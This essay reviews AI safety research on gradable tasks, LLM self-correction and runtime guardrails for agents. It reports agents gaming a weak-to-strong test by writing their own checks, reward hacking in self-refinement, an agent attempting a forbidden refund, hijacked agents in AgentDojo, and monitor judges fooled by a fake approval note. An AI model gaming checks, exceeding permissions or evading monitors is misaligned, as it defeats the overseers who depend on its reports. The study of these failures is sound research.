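Navaie argues that the usual research incentives, novelty and rapid publication, reward improvements in average performance and give too little weight to rare disasters. Tasks with instant grading suit those incentives well. In an online discussion of the alignment field, one junior researcher wrote that newcomers have reason to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that short grants add to the pressure because holders need visible progress before the money runs out. These accounts are plausible, but they don't include a comparison of acceptance or hiring rates for researchers who work on gradable tasks and those who don't.

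Commercial interests probably matter too. AI companies sell coding assistants, so research that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files also improves a product, and the companies already have the test environments for it. How much safety research this draws towards code is unknown, because companies rarely disclose how they divide safety staff among products. Commercial interests don't explain the popularity of mathematics, which few customers pay for, and they can even lead companies to choose tasks that are harder to grade. OpenAI, for example, paid for expert reviews in GDPval because it wanted to measure performance on economically valuable work.

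If sales drive the choice of domain, safety research should spread into law and medicine as AI products for those fields grow, even while grading there stays expensive. If grading costs are the main cause, safety research should stay where it is until someone finds a cheaper way to grade.

### Wentworth's argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the incentives have already done serious damage by leading most of the field to work on easy problems instead of problems that could decide whether humanity survives.

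A selection effect mostly explains why researchers choose tasks that a program can grade. Two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, show how it works. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and soon has some small but tangible results. He and his funders feel that he is making progress, so he stays, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely. When this happens across a whole field, the field fills with people like Bob, even if they are all sincere.

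Wentworth applies the same reasoning to companies. The head of an AI company who wants to keep building AI and needs a safety strategy will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory is most compatible with building it.

Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation for why individuals drift towards easy problems, since selection alone doesn't explain it. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that sensor tampering could hide a failure completely, which would remove the feedback she needs to improve her solution. She briefly wonders whether she could manage without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier, which Wentworth calls flinching away. Afterwards, she might say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often she just doesn't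 think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Arguing her out of one justification achieves little, because she will find another.

Wentworth assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place and only tries to explain why. He also concedes that, under the selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. "Easy" here doesn't mean gradable by a program, since Bob's subject, debate, is meant for questions that people can't check unaided. Still, if tangible results keep people in the field, a domain where a program delivers results within minutes should keep a lot of them.

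### Replies to Wentworth

Many researchers objected in the comments on Wentworth's post. One estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem, and doubted that Wentworth could convince them their agendas were doomed. Another answered that researchers seldom claim their work will solve alignment, only that it is valuable, perhaps as part of a larger solution, and that this is much harder to refute. Others pointed out that the theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge are not proofs of impossibility, so giving up at the first obstacle could also be a mistake. These replies show that Wentworth's premise needs an argument for each agenda, which the post leaves to other writings, but they don't show that the field has chosen well.

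People also disagreed about whether flinching happens. A sceptic said that researchers win respect for raising new difficulties. Someone else recalled colleagues admitting, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed an income and friends. Wentworth suggested that the field recruits too many ordinary science undergraduates, but only about 20% of participants in four recent rounds of MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, were undergraduates.

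The most important objection is that theorists need feedback from experiments. They disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so some must be wrong, and without experiments they may spend years on a mistake. One critic argued that the field's biggest error was waiting too long to experiment on real models. On this view, researchers learn that they are studying the wrong problems by working where they can see results.

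One of Wentworth's supporters accepted much of this and thought that the field would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from the easy ones, but worried that this would take far too long. Bowkis and colleagues worry about repeated testing itself, which corrects errors better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers face the problem in Griffin's drug example, because the decisive test can itself do the damage and the safe tests rely on proxies. The disagreement therefore depends on how much time there is and whether the early, harmless failures resemble the dangerous ones.

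### Testing where the truth is known

Researchers developing new ways to supervise AI have a better reason than convenience to choose gradable tasks. They can tell whether a method leads people to the right verdict only if someone knows what that verdict is. Similarly, doctors try out a new diagnostic test on patients whose condition they have already established.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a common design called sandwiching. A non-expert who could not do the task or judge the model unaided supervises it using the new method. Researchers then measure how far the result falls short of an expert's judgement, which is an approximate upper limit on what good supervision could achieve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early test in which people working with a model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. Other studies of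 such teams have found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

With an answer key, researchers can discover that a model judge is much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's, which they would otherwise miss. In Fiedler's work, two model judges graded two other models' answers to biology questions from a standard multiple-choice test. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's, which is barely better than guessing. Correcting the scores on the assumption that a judge was equally accurate for both models could produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

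This defence justifies tasks with known answers, a much broader category than code and mathematics. In sandwiching, an expert supplies the standard, so researchers could use medical or legal questions on which experts agree, though each label would cost more.

Code can even be a worse test bed, because the model may be able to run the same check as the researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. They chose this problem partly because a program can grade the outcome, which is not true of most alignment research. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. On coding tasks, the agents bypassed the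 weak teacher by writing and running tests to find out which solutions were correct. The team therefore had the agents optimise on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, which was harder to cheat on.

A method that works where the truth is known may not work elsewhere. On the chat data, the agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger production model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects a fault in how it applied the idea. It could tell that the gain was small because it still had answers to compare against.

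A hard-to-supervise task would have no such answers. Sandwiching uses experts to measure how well a method corrects the mistakes of non-experts. Bowkis and colleagues worry about mistakes that experts share, and about AI systems trained for human approval, because that training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. A method could perform perfectly in a sandwiching experiment without ever facing such errors.

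## Does self-correction work only where answers can be checked?

Self-correction works best on tasks where a model can check its own answer. Researchers have mostly tested it on tasks they can grade, but the model can't always check its own answers on those tasks. For example, a program can grade a trivia question from an answer key, but a model that doesn't know the answer learns nothing by rereading its first guess. The evidence on self-correction is easier to interpret if we distinguish what the model can check from what the researcher can check.

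### Answer, critique, revise

In the usual self-correction procedure, a model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with the critique in its context. Some researchers skip the written critique and ask for a revised answer immediately.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how self-correction can go wrong. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how much Terry spends in 30 days by eating two yogurts a day, when four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When they asked it to find problems with this answer, it reported a calculation mistake that wasn't there.

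That was intrinsic self-correction, so the model had to notice and fix any error unaided. External feedback, such as a failed test, helps the model notice errors, which seems to be harder than fixing them. A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found wide agreement that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable. Models had much more trouble producing reliable feedback on their own work.

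### Early gains from the answer key

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The experimenters had used the key to make the model revise only its wrong answers, so revision could not make a correct answer wrong. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without it, the score fell to 74.7% after two rounds of revision. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

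Other gains came from a poor first instruction. In one task, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback made it clear that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first instruction, the first attempts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

Self-correction also uses extra computing time, which might help just as much if used another way. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

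Kamoi and colleagues found similar faults in many other papers. They concluded that no major study had fairly shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks that are unusually easy to check. One such task is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. Another is making 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic.

They found the same problem in safety research. Studies of harmful text often didn't ask the model for harmless content until the revision stage. An improvement in such a study may show only that the model follows instructions, which it could have done the first time if asked.

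### When a second look lowers the score

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate, *h*, is the share of right answers that it spoils. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so revision adds (1 − *a*) × *r* to the score and removes *a* × *h*:

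gain = (1 − a) × r − a × h

If revision corrects 30% of wrong answers (the recovery rate, *r*) and spoils 4% of right ones (the harm rate, *h*), a model that starts at 60% accuracy corrects 12 answers in every 100 and spoils 2.4, for a gain of 9.6 points. A model that starts at 90% corrects 3 and spoils 3.6, so it loses 0.6 points. The gain reaches zero when the starting accuracy, *a*, equals *r* / (*r* + *h*), which is about 88% here. Better models therefore need a much lower harm rate to benefit from revision.

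The formula comes from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Zhang tested 29 downloadable models on maths problems from GSM8K, yes/no questions about a short passage, and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the maths problems and 9 of 26 on the causal questions. All three tests have answer keys, so a task can be easy to grade and still be unsuitable for self-correction.

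The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to the reading questions, some encouraging the model to keep its answer and others to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check.

These results are limited because the procedure varied between models, and Zhang had matching records of individual answers for only two of the maths combinations. In one of those, the score didn't change because the procedure kept the first answer unless the model's output included an explicit request to change it. The study also leaves out the leading commercial models.

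Most replies from a widely used chatbot are presumably harmless already. If 99% are acceptable, the formula implies that the same recovery and harm rates would spoil about 13 good replies for every bad one repaired. Self-correction could still be worthwhile if the bad replies are dangerous and the spoiled ones are only needless refusals. Zhang proposes a formula that gives repaired and spoiled replies different weights, but tested only equal weights.

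### Tasks where a model can check itself

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, present more favourable evidence. They tested five models on six benchmarks, choosing tasks where they thought a second look might help. The clearest success was on Boolean satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find values that meet every condition in a list, such as "A is true or B is false". Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

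Self-correction removed an average of 65.66% of the errors on these puzzles, and every model improved by 3 to 30 points. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on two benchmarks of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge.

Those percentages are shares of all the questions, including those the model got wrong at first. The harm rate is higher because it is a share of only the answers that were right at first. The table gives the rates for two models from this study and two from Zhang's.

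| Study | Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school maths | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 |
| Zhang | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | −1.1 |

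The first two models started from almost the same score, but the one working on puzzles it could check corrected more errors and changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones. The two Llama models had the same recovery rate. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but still lost accuracy because it started with so many more right answers. The smaller one's starting score is very low for grade-school maths, so part of its gain may reflect a poor first attempt.

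Some gains may not involve correction. On a set of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first, then changed about three-quarters of those answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose to 13.5% because it also changed wrong answers to right ones on another 11% of the questions. It seems to have answered the questions again rather than found its errors.

Stav and colleagues also had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 tasks from one reasoning benchmark for how easy their answers are to verify. The correlation between these ratings and the average gain from self-correction was 0.65, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. Self-correction lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points on film recommendations, which the two models rated very hard to verify, and by 3.4 points on spotting sarcasm.

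This is the best evidence that the model's own ability to check matters. The researchers had correct answers for all 23 tasks, so ease of grading can't explain why revision helped on only some of them. But the relationship between verifiability and improvement is loose. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles that scored only 36 out of 100 for verifiability, while the task with the highest verifiability score, 83, gained 3.1 points. The correlation also varied between models, from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stav and colleagues describe the analysis as indicative because the judges may have had their own preferences, though the two judges ranked the tasks similarly, with a correlation of 0.86.

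The instructions may also partly explain the logic puzzle result. The revision instruction told the model to check every condition one by one, while the first instruction only asked for values that met them all. Stav and colleagues made sure the revision instructions gave no new information about the task, but a model told to check its work the first time might still have made fewer errors. They also didn't compare self-correction with other uses of the same computing time, such as a majority vote.

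Self-correction is least necessary on these puzzles, because a short program can check a proposed solution almost instantly and without error. A developer could give the model the result of that check.

Word games provide some evidence that self-correction can help without a clear right answer. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick certain words and avoid others. Reconsidering the clue raised the average score of four of the five models, although only two of the gains were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and did worse. However, these games still have rules that produce a score, and Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, summarising or writing code.

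### Open-ended answers

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested open-ended answers. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and include law essays from the California bar exam and humanities essays from Korean university entrance exams. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no items, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer satisfies each one. The study gave 34 models up to five turns to improve their answers.

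Without feedback, the models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, lost 0.1 points. When the researchers told models which checklist items they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Such feedback reveals the marking scheme, which is more help than users usually give, but the results show that the models could fix most of the faults once they knew about them.

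Self-correction's failures on RefineBench don't seem to be explained just by essays being hard to check. About a third of the problems are mathematics, and law was one of the few domains with noticeable gains, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both improving. Difficulty may matter as much as checkability. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench, but it corrected itself well on a mathematics competition where its first attempts were already reasonably good.

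The grading is also uncertain. Experts with doctorates reviewed the checklists for 100 problems and considered 96.1% of the items appropriate, which supports the choice of criteria but doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 applied them correctly. A better argument or clearer prose also doesn't raise the score unless a checklist item covers it.

### Moral self-correction

Huang and colleagues thought safety might be an exception to their negative results. A model that can't find an error in its reasoning may still be able to detect an offensive reply. Researchers have tested this idea in work on moral self-correction, sometimes with an instruction as simple as "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes".

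Much of the evidence comes from a group around Guangliang Liu of Michigan State University, and it is mixed. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated instructions of this kind improve a model's answers until their quality levels off. This usually takes one round for multiple-choice questions and about six for rewriting offensive text.

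Self-correction can improve scores a great deal. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on questions about stereotypes. On questions about age, the model's share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0%, and to 99.3% when it also wrote out its reasoning.

These questions come from a benchmark called BBQ. A typical question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is forgetful, without giving any evidence about either. The researchers used only questions that the text doesn't settle, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving that answer every time, even if it couldn't recognize a stereotype.

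For offensive text, the researchers used the RealToxicity benchmark and an automatic classifier that scores toxicity. Such classifiers learn from the ratings of people who often disagree. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) looked at what the model changed. In one case, Mistral-7B wrote that a goalkeeper had been suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". Its revisions kept the insult and added that many people had found the remark insensitive. Revisions followed a similar pattern for 87% of 300 sampled prompts, tending to add harmless text and leave the offensive phrase in place.

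Liu and colleagues therefore call moral self-correction superficial. In the goalkeeper example, though, the model failed to correct an error only if quoting an insult is harmful, which people may disagree about. The sentence reports what someone else said, and would be less informative without the insult.

They also compared the model's internal activity with patterns associated with toxic or biased text. Self-correction changed the similarity only slightly. For toxic text, it went from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is weaker evidence than the unchanged phrases, because a model may need to represent a stereotype internally to avoid it.

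In a more direct test, from their study of whether self-correction is innate, Liu and colleagues asked models which of two of their own responses was less toxic. The models chose correctly less often than they had succeeded in making their text less toxic. For four of six kinds of bias, self-correction also made Mistral-7B worse at naming the group that a question stereotyped. So at least the small models tested can improve their scores without recognising what was wrong.

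The models may simply be following the latest instruction. When researchers in the convergence study inserted immoral instructions partway through a conversation, the model's internal activity immediately shifted towards toxicity, even after several rounds of moral instructions. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) traces the apparent self-correction to shortcuts in the training text, where certain phrasings go along with acceptable answers. A newer method may do better. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to infer why a statement is inappropriate, and reports that the skill carries over to other tasks.

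Research on moral self-correction has moved beyond code and mathematics, but it still depends on answer keys and automatic scores. It provides little evidence on whether self-correction works when people disagree about what is harmful, because a benchmark where "unknown" is always the correct answer leaves out questions on which informed people would disagree.

### Training a model to correct itself

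Training can reduce the harm rate. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to make two attempts at each problem. An automatic verifier determined the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. The verifier was available only during training, so at evaluation the model had to keep or change its first answer without it.

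Simpler training methods often taught the model to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing. During training, this earns as much reward as real self-correction. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model in two stages. First, they rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's. Then they rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

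Before training, revision lowered the model's score on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it raised the score from 60.0% to 64.4%. Of this 15.6-point improvement in the effect of revision, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of right answers the model spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from roughly 10% to 14.5%. In mathematics, then, the model mostly learned when not to change its answer. On coding problems, revision added 12.2 points after training, compared with 3.0 before, and most of the improvement came from fixing more errors.

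Kumar and colleagues trained and tested their method only on mathematics and code. The method needs a reward for every attempt, which a mechanical verifier can provide with almost no labour. Other kinds of training require more. For example, Kamoi and colleagues list a project that used about 100,000 examples of human feedback to teach a model to critique and revise summaries.

A model judge could provide feedback more cheaply, but revision may then raise the judge's score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines this risk in essay editing. One model scores an essay and suggests changes, another rewrites it, and people separately rate the quality. Without the human ratings, reward hacking could be indistinguishable from real improvement.

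### Where the method works and where researchers measured it

AI safety methods cluster in domains with automatic checks partly because self-correction works better there. External feedback helps most when it is reliable, as tests can be for code. When models correct themselves without external feedback, results on the 23 reasoning tasks suggest that they benefit more if they can check their own answers. It is therefore sensible for a developer to use self-correction for code and logic puzzles but not for film recommendations.

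Researchers prefer tasks with answer keys mostly because the keys let them measure success. A key doesn't help the model correct itself unless the researcher reveals it, as some early studies did. Models often lose accuracy on reading questions when they try to correct themselves, which shows that a task can be ideal for measuring self-correction even when self-correction works poorly on it. Research on training models to self-correct clusters in mathematics and code for a similar reason, since answers in these domains are easy to check and reward automatically. Those experiments don't show whether the trained skill would fail elsewhere.

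The evidence is thinnest on tasks that a model can check but a program can't grade. For example, a model may be able to tell whether a letter answers every complaint a customer raised, even though no program can reliably score the letter. The gains on law essays suggest that self-correction may sometimes help with this kind of work. To find out how often, researchers would need people to grade the first and revised answers without knowing which was which.

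## Which harms can a runtime check stop?

A runtime check can reliably stop a harm only if a program can recognise it from the agent's actions before the damaging action takes effect. Many useful rules, including spending limits and identity checks, meet this condition. Harms that people dispute, or that appear only months later, mostly don't meet it.

### How a guardrail checks a tool call

With self-correction, the model decides whether to change its output. A runtime guardrail takes that decision away from the model. An agent acts by writing tool calls, short structured requests such as "look up this order" that ordinary software carries out. The guardrail inspects each request before the software runs it.

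Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a symbolic guardrail called Agent-C. It works in four steps:

1. Agent-C reads the model's output and picks out the proposed tool call, including details such as the order number.
2. It looks up any facts the rules depend on, such as who placed the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of everything the agent has done so far, and tests whether the longer record would break a rule.
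4. If the record still complies, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call, and repeats the process until one complies or it reaches a limit on retries.

In one test, a customer asked an online shop's agent to return a digital camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a model judge, immediately looked up the order and revealed its details. Agent-C allows the lookup only after an identity check has succeeded and matched the order's owner.

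Putting a policy in a model's instructions does not always stop the model from breaking it. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C compared the two payment methods and blocked the call.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

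A safety property is a rule for which every violation can be identified from a finite sequence of actions. One example is "Send no messages after reading this file." If the agent reads the file and then sends a message, it has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties. The result covers any monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. A safety property is a rule that meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes no others. Later steps must not be able to undo a violation, because the monitor can't observe them in advance. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to step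 in at a definite moment.

This excludes many rules people care about. Suppose a seller must eventually provide any service a customer has paid for. The seller might still deliver however long the customer has waited, so no finite record proves a violation. A monitor can block every other action the seller tries after taking payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. A monitor therefore can't easily prevent harm caused by a failure to act.

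Runtime checks also can't catch patterns that appear only across many runs. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the example of a required average running time, which no single run can satisfy or violate. Similarly, a lender's agent could have a defensible reason for each loan it refuses and still refuse far more people from one group than from another.

A runtime monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can detect any violation after a finite time, but it can only stop the program. Time still passes while the program is stopped, so the wait can still exceed the limit.

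A monitor that can't enforce the intended rule can sometimes enforce a stricter one. For example, if it can't detect which messages would leak a secret, it can block every message sent after the agent has read the secret. This also blocks harmless messages, and in the extreme case the stricter rule forbids everything.

### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. The main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

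- Total payments to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing further.
- The assistant must never email private information to anyone who is not on an approved list.

A program can check the first two exactly. For the cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any payment that would take the total over the limit. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $450, the program blocks a $60 payment but allows a $50 one. It needs a clock that the assistant can't alter, because changing the date would reset the total. For revocation, it only has to record whether the user has withdrawn access.

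The email rule is harder to check. Looking up a recipient on a list is easy, but whether a text contains private information depends on what the text means. A program can detect a phone number, but it will probably miss that "the new teacher is back from rehab" identifies someone to anyone who knows the school. Checking this condition requires a fallible judge, usually a model.

Ray proves that a guardrail can exactly enforce those safety properties whose violations it can track using its memory and the facts supplied to it. If one of those facts is a judge's verdict, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the verdict is correct. For example, the guardrail can ensure that no flagged email goes to an unapproved address, but it can't ensure that the judge flags every email containing private information.

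### Misses and false blocks

A judge typically gives each action a risk score, and the guardrail blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful actions through (misses) but blocks more harmless ones (false blocks). The information available to a judge determines the lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate, and combining several judges that see the same information can't improve on that limit.

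Better information can help a runtime check stop harmful actions. Ray took 123 actions from AgentDojo, a test of hijacked agents, and showed judge models two versions of each, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from untrusted material the agent had read. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score about 97% of the time. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

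The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. If *p* is the probability that an action breaks the rule, λ the cost of a miss and *w* the cost of a false block, then the guardrail should block when:

λp ≥ w(1 − p)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, the guardrail should block anything with at least a 1% chance of breaking the rule. People who disagree about how bad a harm is will therefore want different thresholds, even if they trust the same judge. This simple calculation ignores how a block affects the agent's later actions.

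Small error rates add up over a long task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, then the share of harmless tasks with at least one false block in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A false-block rate of 2% per step thus interrupts about 64% of harmless 50-step tasks.

| False blocks per step | 10-step tasks interrupted | 50-step tasks interrupted | 200-step tasks interrupted |
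|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

Errors probably cluster in practice. A judge that wrongly flags medical language may block the same task five times and never block most others, so fewer tasks are affected than the table suggests. An interrupted agent may also find another way to finish its task. But the same arithmetic applies to missed attacks, so attackers gain from trying repeatedly. A judge that misses 10% of attacks will let through at least one of ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

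The judges in Ray's experiments performed far worse than assumed in the table. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them attackers' goals, and used a statistical method to choose thresholds that would keep misses below a target. With a 5% target, the method blocked every instruction for every judge. This is weak evidence about the judges, because each threshold was based on about half of the 35 attacks, too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect judge. The 10% target was a more informative test, and Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, met it only by blocking 78% of the harmless instructions.

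Judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray then put two of the guardrails in front of a working agent, with 949 test runs for each setting. The stricter one reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25% to 18%. The more lenient one blocked 12% of calls and had no clear effect on attacks. In 389 matched pairs of runs, the stricter guardrail prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so developers can't predict a guardrail's effect just by scoring recordings of unguarded runs. The agent and both judges were small models, and stronger ones might do much better.

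### How many rules can a program enforce?

Program rules avoid these errors where they apply. Hong and colleagues examined the policies for three kinds of agent and judged that program rules could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Of the 80 agent-safety benchmarks they counted, only five had general verifiable rules.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
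| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | Managing medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. For example, a program can confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, or show a fixed confirmation message before the agent acts. Only five requirements, all medical, needed more elaborate methods that track the order of actions or the movement of information. Yet benchmark designers often leave out even the simple checks. The airline agent in τ²-Bench can cancel a flight that has already flown, because the rule against it appears only in the model's instructions.

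The requirements that program rules could not enforce were of four kinds:

- **Tone and role.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and not offer medical judgements.
- **No invented information.** An airline agent should tell customers only what it has learned from them or from its tools.
- **Following a procedure.** The agent should ask for a customer's details before asking about the trip.
- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

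Developers can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a precise one. For example, they could block the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but it would also turn away a customer who asks for some money back.

The 74% is a share of written requirements, not of possible harms, so a rule about a car's fog lights counts as much as one about a drug dose. It also applies only to agents with narrow jobs and detailed policies. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the team had language models write one, and ten of its 34 enforceable requirements needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Even so, the share was lowest in medicine, where mistakes can do the most damage.

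### Can a guarded agent still do its job?

A guardrail that blocks everything is safe but useless, so Hong and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents completed. The table shows their results with and without program rules.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
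| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Success rose in every case, though only the gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant. After reading the agents' records, Hong and colleagues suggest that success rose because an agent that hits a guardrail receives a message explaining which rule it broke, so it can try something else before it finishes the task wrongly.

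The guardrails also reduced violations to zero, but that result was guaranteed because the team counted only violations of the rules that the guardrails enforce. CAR-bench's own measure of compliance with the whole policy, which relies partly on a model judge, is better evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern with Agent-C on simulated retail and airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77% to 100%, and its task success from 72% to 75%. GPT-5's compliance rose from 84% to 100%, and its task success from 66% to 71%. Models whose weights anyone can download averaged 38% compliance without a guardrail, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with an earlier rule-based system called AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

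Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. They emphasise one experiment in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks were both safe and complete in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and argue that blocking individual actions doesn't make whole tasks safe.

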